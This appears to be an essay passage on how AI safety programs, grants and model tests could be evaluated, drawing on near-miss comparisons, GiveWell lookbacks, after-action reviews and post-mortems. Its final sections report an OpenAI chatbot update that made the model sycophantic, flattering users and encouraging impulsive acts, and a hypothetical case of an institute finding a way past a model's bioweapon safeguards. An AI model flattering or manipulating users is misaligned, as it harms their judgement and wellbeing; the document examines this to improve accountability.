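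Evidence from the British government is inconclusive because the people involved blame each other. Chief analysts most often complained that policy officials didn't understand evaluation evidence and that senior colleagues didn't ask for it. The heads of the policy profession, who oversee those officials' skills, said the evidence wasn't there when they needed it and analysts had too little time to explain it. In the Evaluation Task Force's interviews, some project teams reported a shortage of staff and money, and some said senior people saw evaluation as a luxury. These can be the same problem, since evaluation is likely to lose funding first when senior people consider it a luxury.

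About 68% of infrastructure projects had robust plans, compared with 23% of information technology projects and 2% of military ones (one project out of 44). Military work is secret and its benefits may appear only in a war, so the difficulty of evaluating it probably explains much of that gap. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for information technology, because a department can often measure how long a task took before and after a new system. Perhaps infrastructure teams have more practice.

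The other rival to the incentive explanation is that some people may skip evaluation only because they think it would produce misleading numbers. Teles (2011) makes a good case for such doubts about political advocacy. Whether a campaign succeeds depends heavily on political momentum and its opponents' actions, so counts of meetings or reports are poor measures of its effect. AI policy work has the same problem. Teles still recommends that funders evaluate the advocates themselves, including their strategy and ability to adapt, and the return on a whole portfolio over as long a period as possible. Someone who accepts his argument should be doing this kind of evaluation, and few AI safety funders have published that kind either.

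A program acting out of self-interest would advertise a high placement rate, but people who really think that careers are a misleading measure of success should distrust a high rate as much as a low one and advertise neither. Several programs quote placement rates in recruitment posts or appeals for donations. This suggests that, at least in those programs, doubt about the measure isn't the main reason evaluations are missing. It doesn't show bad faith, since people tend, without noticing, to question an unwelcome number much harder than a welcome one.

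Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. If incentives are the main obstacle, we would expect programs to commission studies when their funding is in trouble and stop when it recovers. Comparing the dates of studies and grants would test this. We would also expect programs to respond quickly when a large funder makes published results a condition of renewal. If the main obstacle is a lack of skills, that condition would mostly produce bad studies, and free expert help would do more good. If it is honest doubt, neither the condition nor the help would change much, and the doubters should be able to describe a result that would change their minds.

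Thomas-Walters has in effect begun one of these tests by publicly offering to help programs design a study, or to find them a researcher who can. A program that lacks only the skills to evaluate its work has little reason to decline the offer.

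## Program evaluation designs that would fit

Thomas-Walters has offered to help programs design a study that would compare applicants they narrowly accepted with applicants they narrowly rejected, mostly using records the programs already hold. Grantmakers that score competing applications could make the same comparison. Single large grants, advice to governments and model tests need other designs, because they have no pool of rejected applicants just below a cutoff.

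### Comparing near misses

A near-miss comparison works because selection is imprecise. The applicant ranked 5th is probably stronger than the one ranked 200th, but the order of the 60th and 61st may depend on who read their applications. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The changes in rating had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two who did best had started out "below average".

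The order of the work matters, because someone who has already seen the results can pick the definitions that flatter the program.

1. Staff recover the original scores and the cutoff. They need the scores as they stood before the decision, since someone may have adjusted a borderline score afterwards to fit it.
2. They fix the outcome. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary measure. A program like MATS, which mainly tries to speed careers up, could also count the months until a person's first safety job.
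3. They decide how close to the cutoff someone must be to count, then register the whole plan publicly with a date on it.
4. They settle whether they may use the data. Applicants supplied it for an admissions decision, so the program needs either their fresh consent or a documented assessment that it has a legitimate interest in the study. It should replace names with codes and publish nothing about individuals. (Asking for consent can bring back the problem with surveys, because people whose careers went badly may not reply. A checkbox on future application forms would mostly avoid this.)
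5. Someone who doesn't know who got in classifies each person's career. Public profiles usually mention a fellowship, so a second person has to remove that line first.

Staff can then compare the two groups directly, but some selection remains, because everyone above the cutoff scored higher than everyone below it. A regression discontinuity design deals with this by fitting a line to the outcomes on each side and measuring the jump between the lines at the cutoff:

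Y = a + τD + b(S − c) + dD(S − c) + error

Y is 1 if the person has a safety job and 0 otherwise, S is the application score, c is the cutoff, and D is 1 for people the program admitted. The slopes b and b + d describe how outcomes change with the score on each side of the cutoff. τ is the program's effect at the cutoff.

In the invented fellowship, 70 of the 100 fellows and 55 of 100 similar rejected applicants held safety jobs. Suppose the cutoff score was 70, the fellows' scores were spread evenly from 70 to 80 and the rejected applicants' from 60 to 70, and each extra point was associated with a half-percentage-point higher chance of a safety job. The groups' average scores differ by ten points, so selection accounts for five of the 15 percentage points between them, and the jump at the cutoff is the remaining ten. If the program had the same effect on all the fellows, it produced ten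 additional placements at $300,000 each, instead of 15 at $200,000.

### A precedent from Dutch science

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this approach on a Dutch program that gives €250,000 grants to recent PhDs. The funder ranked applicants by score and funded everyone above a cutoff. In each competition, the researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

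| Later result | Just below the line | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later funding, excluding the first grant. Applicants with neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no comparable gap, which is good evidence that the grant, rather than ability, caused the difference. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations. An AI safety fellowship could easily advance careers without a measurable increase in research, and it would look successful in a study that counted only jobs.

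Part of the gap arose because rejected applicants applied for later grants less often. A near-miss comparison includes this discouragement in the grant's estimated effect. If rejection by a fellowship puts people off AI safety, the gap will overstate what the fellowship adds to the field, because without the fellowship they would not have been rejected.

Researchers have since repeated the comparison with 14 funding programs in Europe and North America, and found a much smaller effect. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. So most of the 11-point gap came from selection, and a funder that compared all its winners with all its losers would have greatly overestimated the effect of early funding. The researchers also warn against following only the losers who apply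 again, since these are probably the stronger ones. The same caution applies to studying the careers of people who apply to MATS more than once.

### Why programs would have to pool their data

Most AI safety programs are too small to do this alone. For a direct comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

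where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in safety jobs. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the program has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size.

| Share in safety jobs | People per group, direct comparison | People per group, regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% against 40% | 94 | about 380 |
| 70% against 55% | about 160 | about 640 |
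| 55% against 45% | 388 | about 1,550 |

The last column is four times the middle one because a regression discontinuity estimates the value of each line at the cutoff, using data from only one side of it. If scores are spread evenly, this takes four times as many people as estimating an average with the same precision. With only 100 people on each side, the invented fellowship's ten-point jump would have a margin of error of about 27 points.

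LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people a round. Even if it counted every fellow as a borderline case, it would need six to eight rounds to detect a 20-point difference. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes that programs pool their data. If each of the 17 audited programs contributed the six people just above its cutoff and the six just below, one round would give 102 people in each group. That is enough to detect a 20-point difference, and four rounds could detect a 10-point one. A regression discontinuity would still need about 16 rounds to detect a 10-point difference, so directly comparing the two groups is more realistic for now.

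Pooling would require the programs to agree on what counts as a safety job and to share data about people who applied to several of them. The pooled average could also hide one excellent program among several useless ones. Kairos is already building a database of participants and applicants who agree to be in it, which might cover the data sharing.

Some programs also lack a clean cutoff. At MATS, mentors choose their own fellows, so the natural comparison is between each mentor's last choice and the runner-up. Where a score influences admission without deciding it, evaluators can divide the jump in outcomes at a threshold score by the jump in the chance of admission. Suppose applicants just above the threshold have a 70% chance of getting in and those just below have a 20% chance. If those just above were also five percentage points more likely to get safety jobs, that would imply that admission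 raised the chance of a safety job by ten points. This "fuzzy" version needs an even larger sample.

Even a large pooled study would cover only fellows near the admissions cutoff, who may not represent the best ones. Finding no effect on them would be a reason to admit fewer people, but not necessarily to close the program.

### Looking back at single grants

For a single large grant, the best model is GiveWell, which researches charities, mostly in global health, and directs donations to those it expects to do the most good per dollar. In 2025 it began publishing "lookbacks", reviews of past grants that it usually conducts two or three years after the grant. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes the method: staff gather data, talk to the people involved, estimate again what the grant achieved, and compare the result with their original estimate. *Looking Back to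 Give Better* (2026) is the transcript of a webinar in which GiveWell staff discussed four cases.

| Grant | Original estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: cash for vaccinating children in Nigeria, $17 million | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers in three African countries, about $65 million | About 5 million users | About 2 million |
| Against Malaria Foundation: bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Child deaths cut by about 25% | About as expected |
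| Results for Development: advice to Tanzania's government, about $13 million | 5 times as good as the benchmark | 9 times, but very uncertain |

New Incentives turned out about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had estimated, mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40. GiveWell estimated the 7,900 deaths averted with a model based on costs, enrolment and an earlier randomised trial of the program, not by a direct count, so the figure depends on that model's accuracy. Twelve days after publishing, GiveWell found a mistake in its estimate for all its funding of the charity, raised that estimate from about 27,000 deaths averted to about 45,000, and explained the error on the same page.

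The chlorine dispensers show why outside data matter. Evidence Action, the charity that ran them, had its own staff test for chlorine by matching water samples to a color wheel. In its September 2025 *Lookback* on the program, GiveWell estimated that the number of users was only about 20% below the original forecast. It was still waiting for independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi. After those surveys, GiveWell concluded that only about a third as many people were using the dispensers as it had thought, though its rounded totals (2 million against 5 million) imply a slightly higher share. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, it did not renew the funding in those two countries. Evidence Action, in *Following the evidence even when it's hard*, acknowledged "systematic biases" that it had failed to catch. A fellowship that has its own staff survey alumni could make the same kind of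 mistake.

AI safety has no unit like deaths averted, but GiveWell's two biggest surprises came from simpler measures, the cost per child and the number of users. A funder could check the cost per fellow, or how many developers use a tool it funded, without needing agreement on how to measure safety.

Malaria net campaigns reached different provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo at different times, so GiveWell could compare children born just before a campaign with children born just after. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* reports that the risk of death fell by about a quarter, close to what GiveWell had assumed. Staff also compared three sets of survey data and paid for interviews in five provinces, where people described distributors favouring their friends and nets ending up in log rafts. In May 2026 GiveWell approved another $276 million for nets in the country. Coefficient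 Giving, which keeps its reviews of AI safety grantees internal, is one of the funders (GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026)).

AI safety groups could use staggered timing too. If an organisation opens courses in ten cities over five years, an evaluator can compare the change in how many people enter the field from each city after its course opens with the change over the same period in cities still waiting for one. The organisation would have to choose the order of cities for reasons unrelated to where interest was already growing.

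### What the Tanzanian case offers for policy work

The Tanzanian grants are the closest of the four to AI policy work. Results for Development, a nonprofit, at first bought an antibiotic for childhood pneumonia, then increasingly advised the health ministry on buying and distributing it. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of government health facilities with the drug in stock rose from 48% to 90%. But the ministry had wanted to make the drug more available all along, and might have done so without the nonprofit's help.

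GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on the program tries to estimate what would have happened without the grants by looking at medicines they didn't target. Surveyors tracked four of these medicines from May 2020 to March 2022, a period in which the antibiotic's availability rose by ten percentage points.

| Comparison medicine | Change in availability | Implied effect on the antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc and rehydration salts | −10 points | +20 points |
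| Benzylpenicillin | +6 | +4 |
| Iron and folic acid | +14 | −4 |
| Paracetamol | +37 | −27 |

The grants look very successful or harmful depending on which row is used as the comparison, and GiveWell says it should have chosen one in advance. Zinc and rehydration salts are a reasonable choice because they had also lost their external funding, when a UNICEF contract ended in 2016. But they make the grants look best, and the government could more easily replace them with similar products.

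Interviews produced better evidence. The ministry had been forecasting demand from the amount of the drug that clinics dispensed, which underestimated need at clinics that had run out. Results for Development changed the forecasting model, and the estimate of demand rose by 35%. A government official agreed that the ministry had followed this advice and had probably bought more of the drug as a result. GiveWell also interviewed the ministry's chief pharmacist without Results for Development present, and he confirmed that the nonprofit had helped with the forecasts.

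GiveWell (2026) drew lessons from five programs of this kind. It plans to talk to officials directly, measure the starting point, and write down what it expects to happen and when. It also wants independent data, because in one Indian program the grantee's surveys showed coverage rising by 34 percentage points, while the government's showed a rise of 17. Because governments change their plans, it intends to spend less time on detailed cost-effectiveness models for such grants and more on whether the grantee has a good record with officials.

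A funder of AI policy work that pays a group to advise a ministry could record which decision the group hopes to change and by what date. It could also name a comparable decision that the group isn't working on. Two years later, someone from the funder could interview the officials without the group present. The officials may still be polite about people they expect to meet again, so it's better to ask what the group changed than whether it was helpful.

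### Tracing one decision

The story about the forecasting model is persuasive because each step left evidence to check: a flawed method, a correction, a higher forecast and probably a larger order. Two methods make this kind of checking systematic, and both suit company policies and model tests, which rarely have a comparison group.

In contribution analysis, the evaluator writes out the theory of change, collects evidence on each step, and lists everything else that could have produced the same result. The evaluator then looks for more evidence on whichever step or rival explanation is still most doubtful. The evaluator usually concludes that the intervention was one cause among several. Process tracing examines a single step more closely. The evaluator works out what traces each explanation would have left, then looks for them. Some traces are necessary, so an explanation fails without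 them. Others would be very unlikely if the explanation were false, so finding one is strong evidence for it, but not finding one proves little.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 May. On 10 April, a government institute reports a way to get past the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The company releases the model on 22 May with a new filter, and the institute wants to claim credit. An evaluator could check that claim against five kinds of document.

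| Document | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Release calendar, with its edit history | The date moved after 10 April | The date had already moved |
| The company's own list of known flaws | No entry for this flaw before 10 April | An earlier entry with a fix scheduled |
| Minutes of the release meeting | Managers cited the institute's finding | Managers cited an unfinished feature |
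| Code history of the new filter | Work began after the report | The filter was nearly finished by then |
| The institute's second test | The attack no longer works | The attack still works |

Bayes' rule makes the weighing explicit:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 30% chance that the institute's report changed the decision, or odds of 3 to 7. The calendar shows that the date moved after 10 April. The evaluator thinks this was 90% likely if the report mattered and 45% likely if it didn't, so the odds double to 6 to 7, or 46%. Minutes that cite the finding might be 40% likely if the report mattered and 2% likely otherwise, so finding them would raise the probability to about 94%. If the minutes don't mention the finding, the probability falls only to about 34%, because many meetings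 leave poor records. Now suppose the evaluator has the calendar but can't see the minutes, and learns that the company's own testers recorded the flaw on 2 April and scheduled a fix. If the evaluator considers this ten times as likely when the report made no difference, the probability falls from 46% to about 8%.

The probabilities here are invented, and an evaluator's real ones would also be judgements. The evaluator should write them down before opening the files, and should count two documents as one if the second only repeats the first. The 94% applies only to whether the report changed this release. Without the report, the company's testers might have found the same flaw a week later, and their record on earlier models is the best guide to how likely that was.

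Most of these documents belong to the company. An institute could ask for access to them in its testing agreement, before either side knows what the test will find. An evaluator could then read the files in confidence and publish only totals, such as how many of 20 tests changed a release. The evaluator should draw the cases at random from all the institute's tests, because the institute would naturally pick the ones that seemed to have an effect. GiveWell's reviews of advisory programs took one or two weeks each, and these cases would probably take longer. The company may refuse access, or write its minutes more carefully once it knows who will read them.

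### Committing before the results are in

None of these designs changes what an institution stands to lose from a bad result. Four arrangements could help with that, and all work best if the institution adopts them while it still expects good results.

The easiest design is to record predictions when approving a grant, which takes a few minutes. Its main weakness is that people predict the wrong things. An early version of GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on New Incentives, since replaced, lists 21 forecasts. Eight were accurate, but none of the 21 was an explicit forecast of how many children would enrol or how fast the program would expand. Staff may also score their own predictions, as Open Philanthropy's staff usually did. A funder could require a forecast of the number that the case for the grant depends on most, and have a colleague score it.

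A second arrangement is to set aside a fixed share of the budget for evaluation. During the 2024 argument about the Long-Term Future Fund, one participant suggested spending 2% of its grant money on an outside evaluation. Assuming grants of $1 million a year, that would provide $60,000 to review three years' grants, enough to pay a competent person for four to six months. The fund was much larger by then, and 2% of the $9.1 million it granted in the year to March 2023 would have been about $180,000. The fund would have 2% less to grant, but would make up for this if the evaluation made the remaining grants just over 2% better.

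Reserving 2% of each grant for evaluation would achieve very little if the money were spread evenly, because 2% of a $40,000 grant is $800. A funder should pool the money and study a sample of grants properly. A small program couldn't pay for much of a study on its own, since 2% of AI Safety Camp's budget is at most $6,000. Managers may also spend the reserve on other things when money is short, so it would be safer with someone outside the program.

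The third arrangement is to hire outside evaluators. They cost more than staff because they have to learn the field first, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. It helps if a funder or a group of programs, rather than the program under review, chooses and pays the evaluator. The evaluator also has to collect some of the data, because an independent analysis of the dispensers that used only Evidence Action's figures would have repeated Evidence Action's mistake.

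The fourth design is to agree on publication before anyone knows the results. The contract would name a date and say what the institution may remove, such as personal details or working attacks on a model, and the evaluator would report how much the institution had removed. For grants to individuals, the evaluator could publish totals and share its judgement of each grant only with the funder and the people concerned. The agreement takes almost no work to write, but the institution can no longer withhold a bad result, and staff may be less frank in interviews. Programs that expect to do badly can decline to sign. A funder could prevent that by making the agreement a condition of every grant above, say, $1 million, although a program with other backers could still turn the money down.

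## After-action reviews and whether their lessons are used

Most of the studies described so far can't start until people or projects have had a year or two to produce results. An after-action review can take half an hour on the day the work finishes. The people who did the work discuss what they meant to do, what happened, why, and what they should change. They can learn a good deal about how to run the next grant round or model test, though not whether a grant or test made AI safer.

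### How the US Army runs a review

The U.S. Army introduced after-action reviews in the 1970s to learn from mock battles at its training centres. *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (Garvin, 2000) reports that officers took about a decade to accept the practice fully. During the 1991 Gulf War, small groups of soldiers began holding reviews on their own initiative.

After-action reviews are group discussions partly because nobody sees a whole battle, even a mock one. The U.S. Army Research Institute notes that uncertainty and stress obscure how each person's actions affected the result, so even the people running an exercise may not know how well a unit did. Traditionally, a senior officer instead gave a critique, telling everyone what they had done wrong.

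The U.S. Army's *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews*, a training circular from 1993, set the standard procedure. A later circular, the U.S. Army's *After Action Reviews and Reports*, reduces it to five questions:

1. What should have happened?
2. What did happen?
3. Why?
4. How can we repeat what went well?
5. How can we correct what went badly?

Garvin recommends spending about a quarter of the time on the first two questions, a quarter on the third, and half on what to do next time.

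Suppose a platoon planned to reach a bridge by dawn and arrived two hours late. The commander thinks the drivers were too slow, and in a critique he would have told them to go faster. In an after-action review, a driver explains that they waited at a junction for a guide who never came. The guide explains that the meeting time had changed, and that the message went out on a radio channel he couldn't receive. The platoon decides that in future everyone must confirm any change of time.

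Everyone who took part should attend the review if the group isn't too large. A leader asks open questions and keeps the discussion on the plan and what happened. In small units, the unit's own leader usually does this, and the review may last only minutes. Formal reviews, normally for platoons and larger units, have outside observers and can take several hours. The Army holds reviews at the end of an exercise or after each major phase, while people still remember the details and can use the lessons in the next attempt.

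Rank matters less than usual in a review because the most junior person present may be the only one who knows why something went wrong. Blame gets in the way because people who expect punishment will keep quiet about their mistakes. Training slides from the Army Study Guide tell leaders not to embarrass anyone, judge performance or compare units. (A private may still hesitate to contradict a captain, whatever the slides recommend.)

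An after-action review passes the first two of the four tests for an ex-post evaluation, because it concerns a specific event and compares the result with the plan. It usually fails the third, because participants look for causes they can act on and so may overlook luck and outside events. A platoon that won because the other side got lost could easily conclude that its tactics were good.

### Evidence that reviews improve performance

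Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples from 31 studies, with 2,136 participating individuals or teams, in a 2013 meta-analysis. To combine studies that measured performance differently, they used a standardised difference:

d = (average performance with reviews − average performance without) ÷ standard deviation

The average effect size (d) was 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The reviews lasted about 18 minutes on average, so this is a large effect for very little time.

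Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the result as a 25% improvement, and other writers often repeat that figure. Their percentages match gains in percentile rank, not percentage increases in performance. With an effect size (d) of 0.67, an average team would move from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. If teams averaged 100 points with a standard deviation of 10, that would take only 6.7 extra points.

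A 2021 meta-analysis by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur covered 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average d of 0.79. It presumably shares many studies with the earlier one, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. It too is mostly about training.

The details of the 2013 analysis show where the evidence is strong and where it is thin.

| Type of sample | Samples | Average d |
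|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 |
| Real tasks | 6 | 0.56 |
| Medical settings | 28 | 0.66 |
| Other settings | 18 | 0.69 |
| Review led by a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 |
| No facilitator | 2 | 0.25 |

Most participants were practising on simulated tasks, and many were medical staff. Teams had about five members. Many studies didn't assign people to reviews at random, and 29 samples had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. But the 17 samples with a comparison group showed a similar effect (0.72), which counts against that explanation. Effects were larger for subjective ratings of performance (1.07) than for objective measures (0.58), and the lower figure is probably the safer estimate. A facilitator seems to help, but two samples are far too few to show how much.

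Like these teams, an office that tests AI models repeats similar work and can often find out within days what went wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute later found misconfigured tasks and a lack of live monitoring in its July 2026 cyber test, and a small team could find such problems by reviewing a round of tests together. There is still little evidence on whether testers who run smoother tests have more influence on developers.

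At the end of a grant round, a grantmaking office knows whether decisions were late or advisers disagreed, but it won't know for years whether it chose well. Staff who discuss their choices too soon may even learn the wrong lesson, for example that a quick decision was good because it pleased the applicant. Reviews should therefore help a funder run its grant rounds better, but there is little reason to expect them to improve its judgement about which projects will succeed.

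A funder shouldn't use an after-action review to decide whose grant to renew or whom to promote. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli count only non-punitive discussions as true reviews. They cite research showing that people become defensive and share less when they think the results could be used against them. The World Bank's evaluators also found that ratings distracted managers from learning.

### Post-mortems and accident investigations

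Software companies and aviation authorities have developed their own ways of learning from failure, and they deal differently with fear of blame.

When a large website goes down, the engineers who dealt with the outage often write a blameless post-mortem, a practice that Google's engineers helped to popularise. The writers assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why a reasonable person could have made the mistake. If an engineer deleted the wrong database, they ask why the system let one person do that with one command. Google's published template includes a list of follow-up tasks, each with an owner and an entry in the bug tracker.

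The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil air accident in the United States to find the probable cause and recommend changes. It is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the companies.

| | After-action review | Blameless post-mortem | US air accident investigation |
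|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The team itself | The engineers involved, with colleagues reviewing the draft | An independent agency |
| Who is protected | Participants, by custom | Staff, by company policy | Those facing lawsuits, because courts can't use the board's report in suits for damages |
| Who must respond | The team's leader | The owner of each task | The Secretary of Transportation, within 90 days, to recommendations made to the department |

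The US National Transportation Safety Board can't order anyone to change anything. But when it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires the Secretary to reply in writing, saying whether the department will adopt it and giving reasons if it refuses. The board publishes its recommendations and tracks whether the responses are acceptable, so an organisation can't ignore one unnoticed.

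The protection is also limited. For instance, the regulator can still suspend a pilot's licence. An AI company that publishes a frank post-mortem has even less protection in court.

An outside investigation would cost too much and take too long for most failures at a fund or a testing institute. It is worthwhile when the harm is serious or when senior managers made the decision under review, because a team is unlikely to blame its own bosses in front of them. The AI Security Institute's plan to have METR review its July incident is a modest version of an outside investigation.

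### Lessons that nobody applies

A review achieves nothing if its participants agree on a change and then go back to working as before. The political scientist Thomas Birkland thinks this is common after disasters. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he argues that many official "lessons learned" reports have little to do with the real causes of a disaster or its solutions. He calls these reports fantasy documents and says officials produce them to prove that someone in authority has "done something".

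Emergency services seem to have the same trouble even when their reports are sincere. *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006) describes responders who identify lessons fairly easily but repeat the mistakes at incident after incident, though it calls much of its evidence anecdotal. Repeated mistakes may also make the problem look worse than it is, because reports list what went wrong and seldom mention problems that earlier lessons prevented.

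A better test is to count how many of a review's lessons the organisation applied. In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic, and the report on the exercise listed 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, several months into the covid pandemic, officials had fully dealt with only eight of them. Some of the others may have needed money or new laws, and part of the work had stalled because the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal.

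The usual remedy is to give each lesson an owner, a deadline and a later check. Each of these prevents a different failure:

- A lesson such as "we should communicate better" belongs to nobody, so nobody is at fault when it lapses. A named person can be asked about it.
- Without a deadline, routine work will usually seem more urgent.
- Owners tend to mark their own tasks as complete, so someone else should look for evidence.

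The checker should first ask whether the change happened, and then whether it worked. A fund could hire a second administrator as promised and still answer applicants late. The checker also shouldn't rely on the next result alone, because an unusually bad period, like Connecticut's record year for road deaths, will probably be followed by a better one whatever staff do.

Birkland's argument allows that some official reviews are useful. According to a Scholars Strategy Network summary of his work (2013), investigators can learn even in the rush after a disaster if they plan around the predictable pitfalls. Readers outside the organisation still have to tell a sincere review from a fantasy document, and the best way is to check a year later whether its lessons were used.

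### OpenAI's review of a flattering chatbot

OpenAI's account of a failed update in April 2025 is old enough to check in this way. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In some conversations it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger or encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) appeared on 2 May, a week after the release, and addresses much the same questions as the Army's.

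OpenAI had meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early view was that the changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results than to these testers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

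OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

Willison (2025), a programmer who had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, compared this one to a good post-mortem of a software outage. OpenAI deserves the praise for admitting that its managers overruled a warning. But later reporting by the *New York Times*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, differs from OpenAI's account in two important ways.

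OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. They also report that users in the trial were more likely to come back daily, which had become an important measure of the product's success. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI admitted, and there was a commercial reason to discount it.

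The other difference concerns the remedy, which OpenAI described as a return to a version with more balanced responses. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version dated from late March and was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. In March, Altman had received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. OpenAI treated the April release as the event under review, and so left out a problem that had begun at least a month earlier.

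The company promised changes but named no owner and set almost no deadlines. Its later documents still make some of them possible to check.

The clearest progress was on testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new default model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI had trained the model on a sycophancy score, so it may partly have learned to satisfy that measure. The results from real conversations are more convincing, and outside researchers quoted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found GPT-5 safer in conversations about mental health.

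OpenAI then paid more attention to a related danger, unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says that tests for this had become part of the safety review before a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant although it did slightly worse on these tests than the version it replaced. It did better than the August version. Releasing it may have been reasonable given the small decline. But in May 2025 the company had promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, and it hadn't said how bad they would have to be, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise. By May 2026, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the tests used simulated users in long conversations, where some problems appear only gradually. The card's safety sections give no separate score for sycophancy.

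OpenAI had also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its *Model Release Notes* do announce a small change to GPT-5.5 Instant's style in May 2026. They describe what improved and mention a discontinued feature, but list no known weaknesses in the model's behaviour.

| Promise in May 2025 | Later public evidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Scores for GPT-5 | Yes for GPT-5; unclear since |
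| Let behaviour problems block a launch | More tests before launch, but no known case of a blocked one | Unclear |
| Improve automated tests and user trials | Simulated long conversations; trials that measure emotional dependence | Yes |
| Give expert testers' doubts more weight | None found | Unclear |
| Sometimes run an early trial with volunteers | None found | Unclear |
| Test more thoroughly against its published rules for model behaviour | None found | Unclear |
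| Announce small updates and their limitations | Small updates announced, limitations missing in at least one case | Partly |

Most of the unclear rows concern meetings that outsiders never see, so they don't show that OpenAI broke its word. OpenAI could have settled most of them by naming an owner and a date for each promise and publishing a short update a year later. The most important lesson, to listen to the testers even when the usage figures look good, is also the hardest to check. The pressure behind the original decision didn't go away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

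GPT-4o itself stayed available to some users until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it.

### A review at the end of a grant round

A funder could start with something much smaller. Suppose a fund expects 150 applications and plans to answer everyone within eight weeks, but receives 300 and takes 13. Two strong applicants accept other jobs while they wait.

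1. Before the round opens, staff write down what they expect: the number of applications, the time to a decision, and how often they will need outside advice. Without this page, the first question of the review has no reliable answer.
2. Within a week of the last decision, one person prepares a timeline from the records. It shows that the typical application spent five of the 13 weeks waiting for an outside expert. The same person collects anonymous comments from applicants, including those the fund rejected.
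3. Everyone who handled applications meets for 90 minutes, including the administrator who answered the emails. Someone from another team leads the discussion, and the head of the fund speaks last.
4. They spend about 20 minutes on what they planned and what happened, 20 on why, and the rest on the next round. The experts, it turns out, first heard about the applications when they arrived in their inboxes.
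5. The group picks no more than three changes and writes each one so that a stranger could check it. "Involve experts earlier" is too vague. "By 1 March, Priya will have 40 hours of experts' time reserved for the spring round" is specific enough.
6. The fund publishes a page with the planned and actual figures and the changes it has chosen. It leaves out individual applicants and says who will check the changes.
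7. Before the next round opens, that person asks to see the reserved hours. Afterwards, the next review begins with the old list and compares the time applications spent waiting for experts, which is a better guide than the total time because the number of applications may have changed.

With eight people, the meeting takes 12 hours of staff time, and the preparation might take another day. Nobody at the meeting can yet know whether the fund chose the right projects. Before they leave, the attendees should set a date, perhaps two years away, for someone to check what the grants achieved, and store the forecasts where that person can find them.
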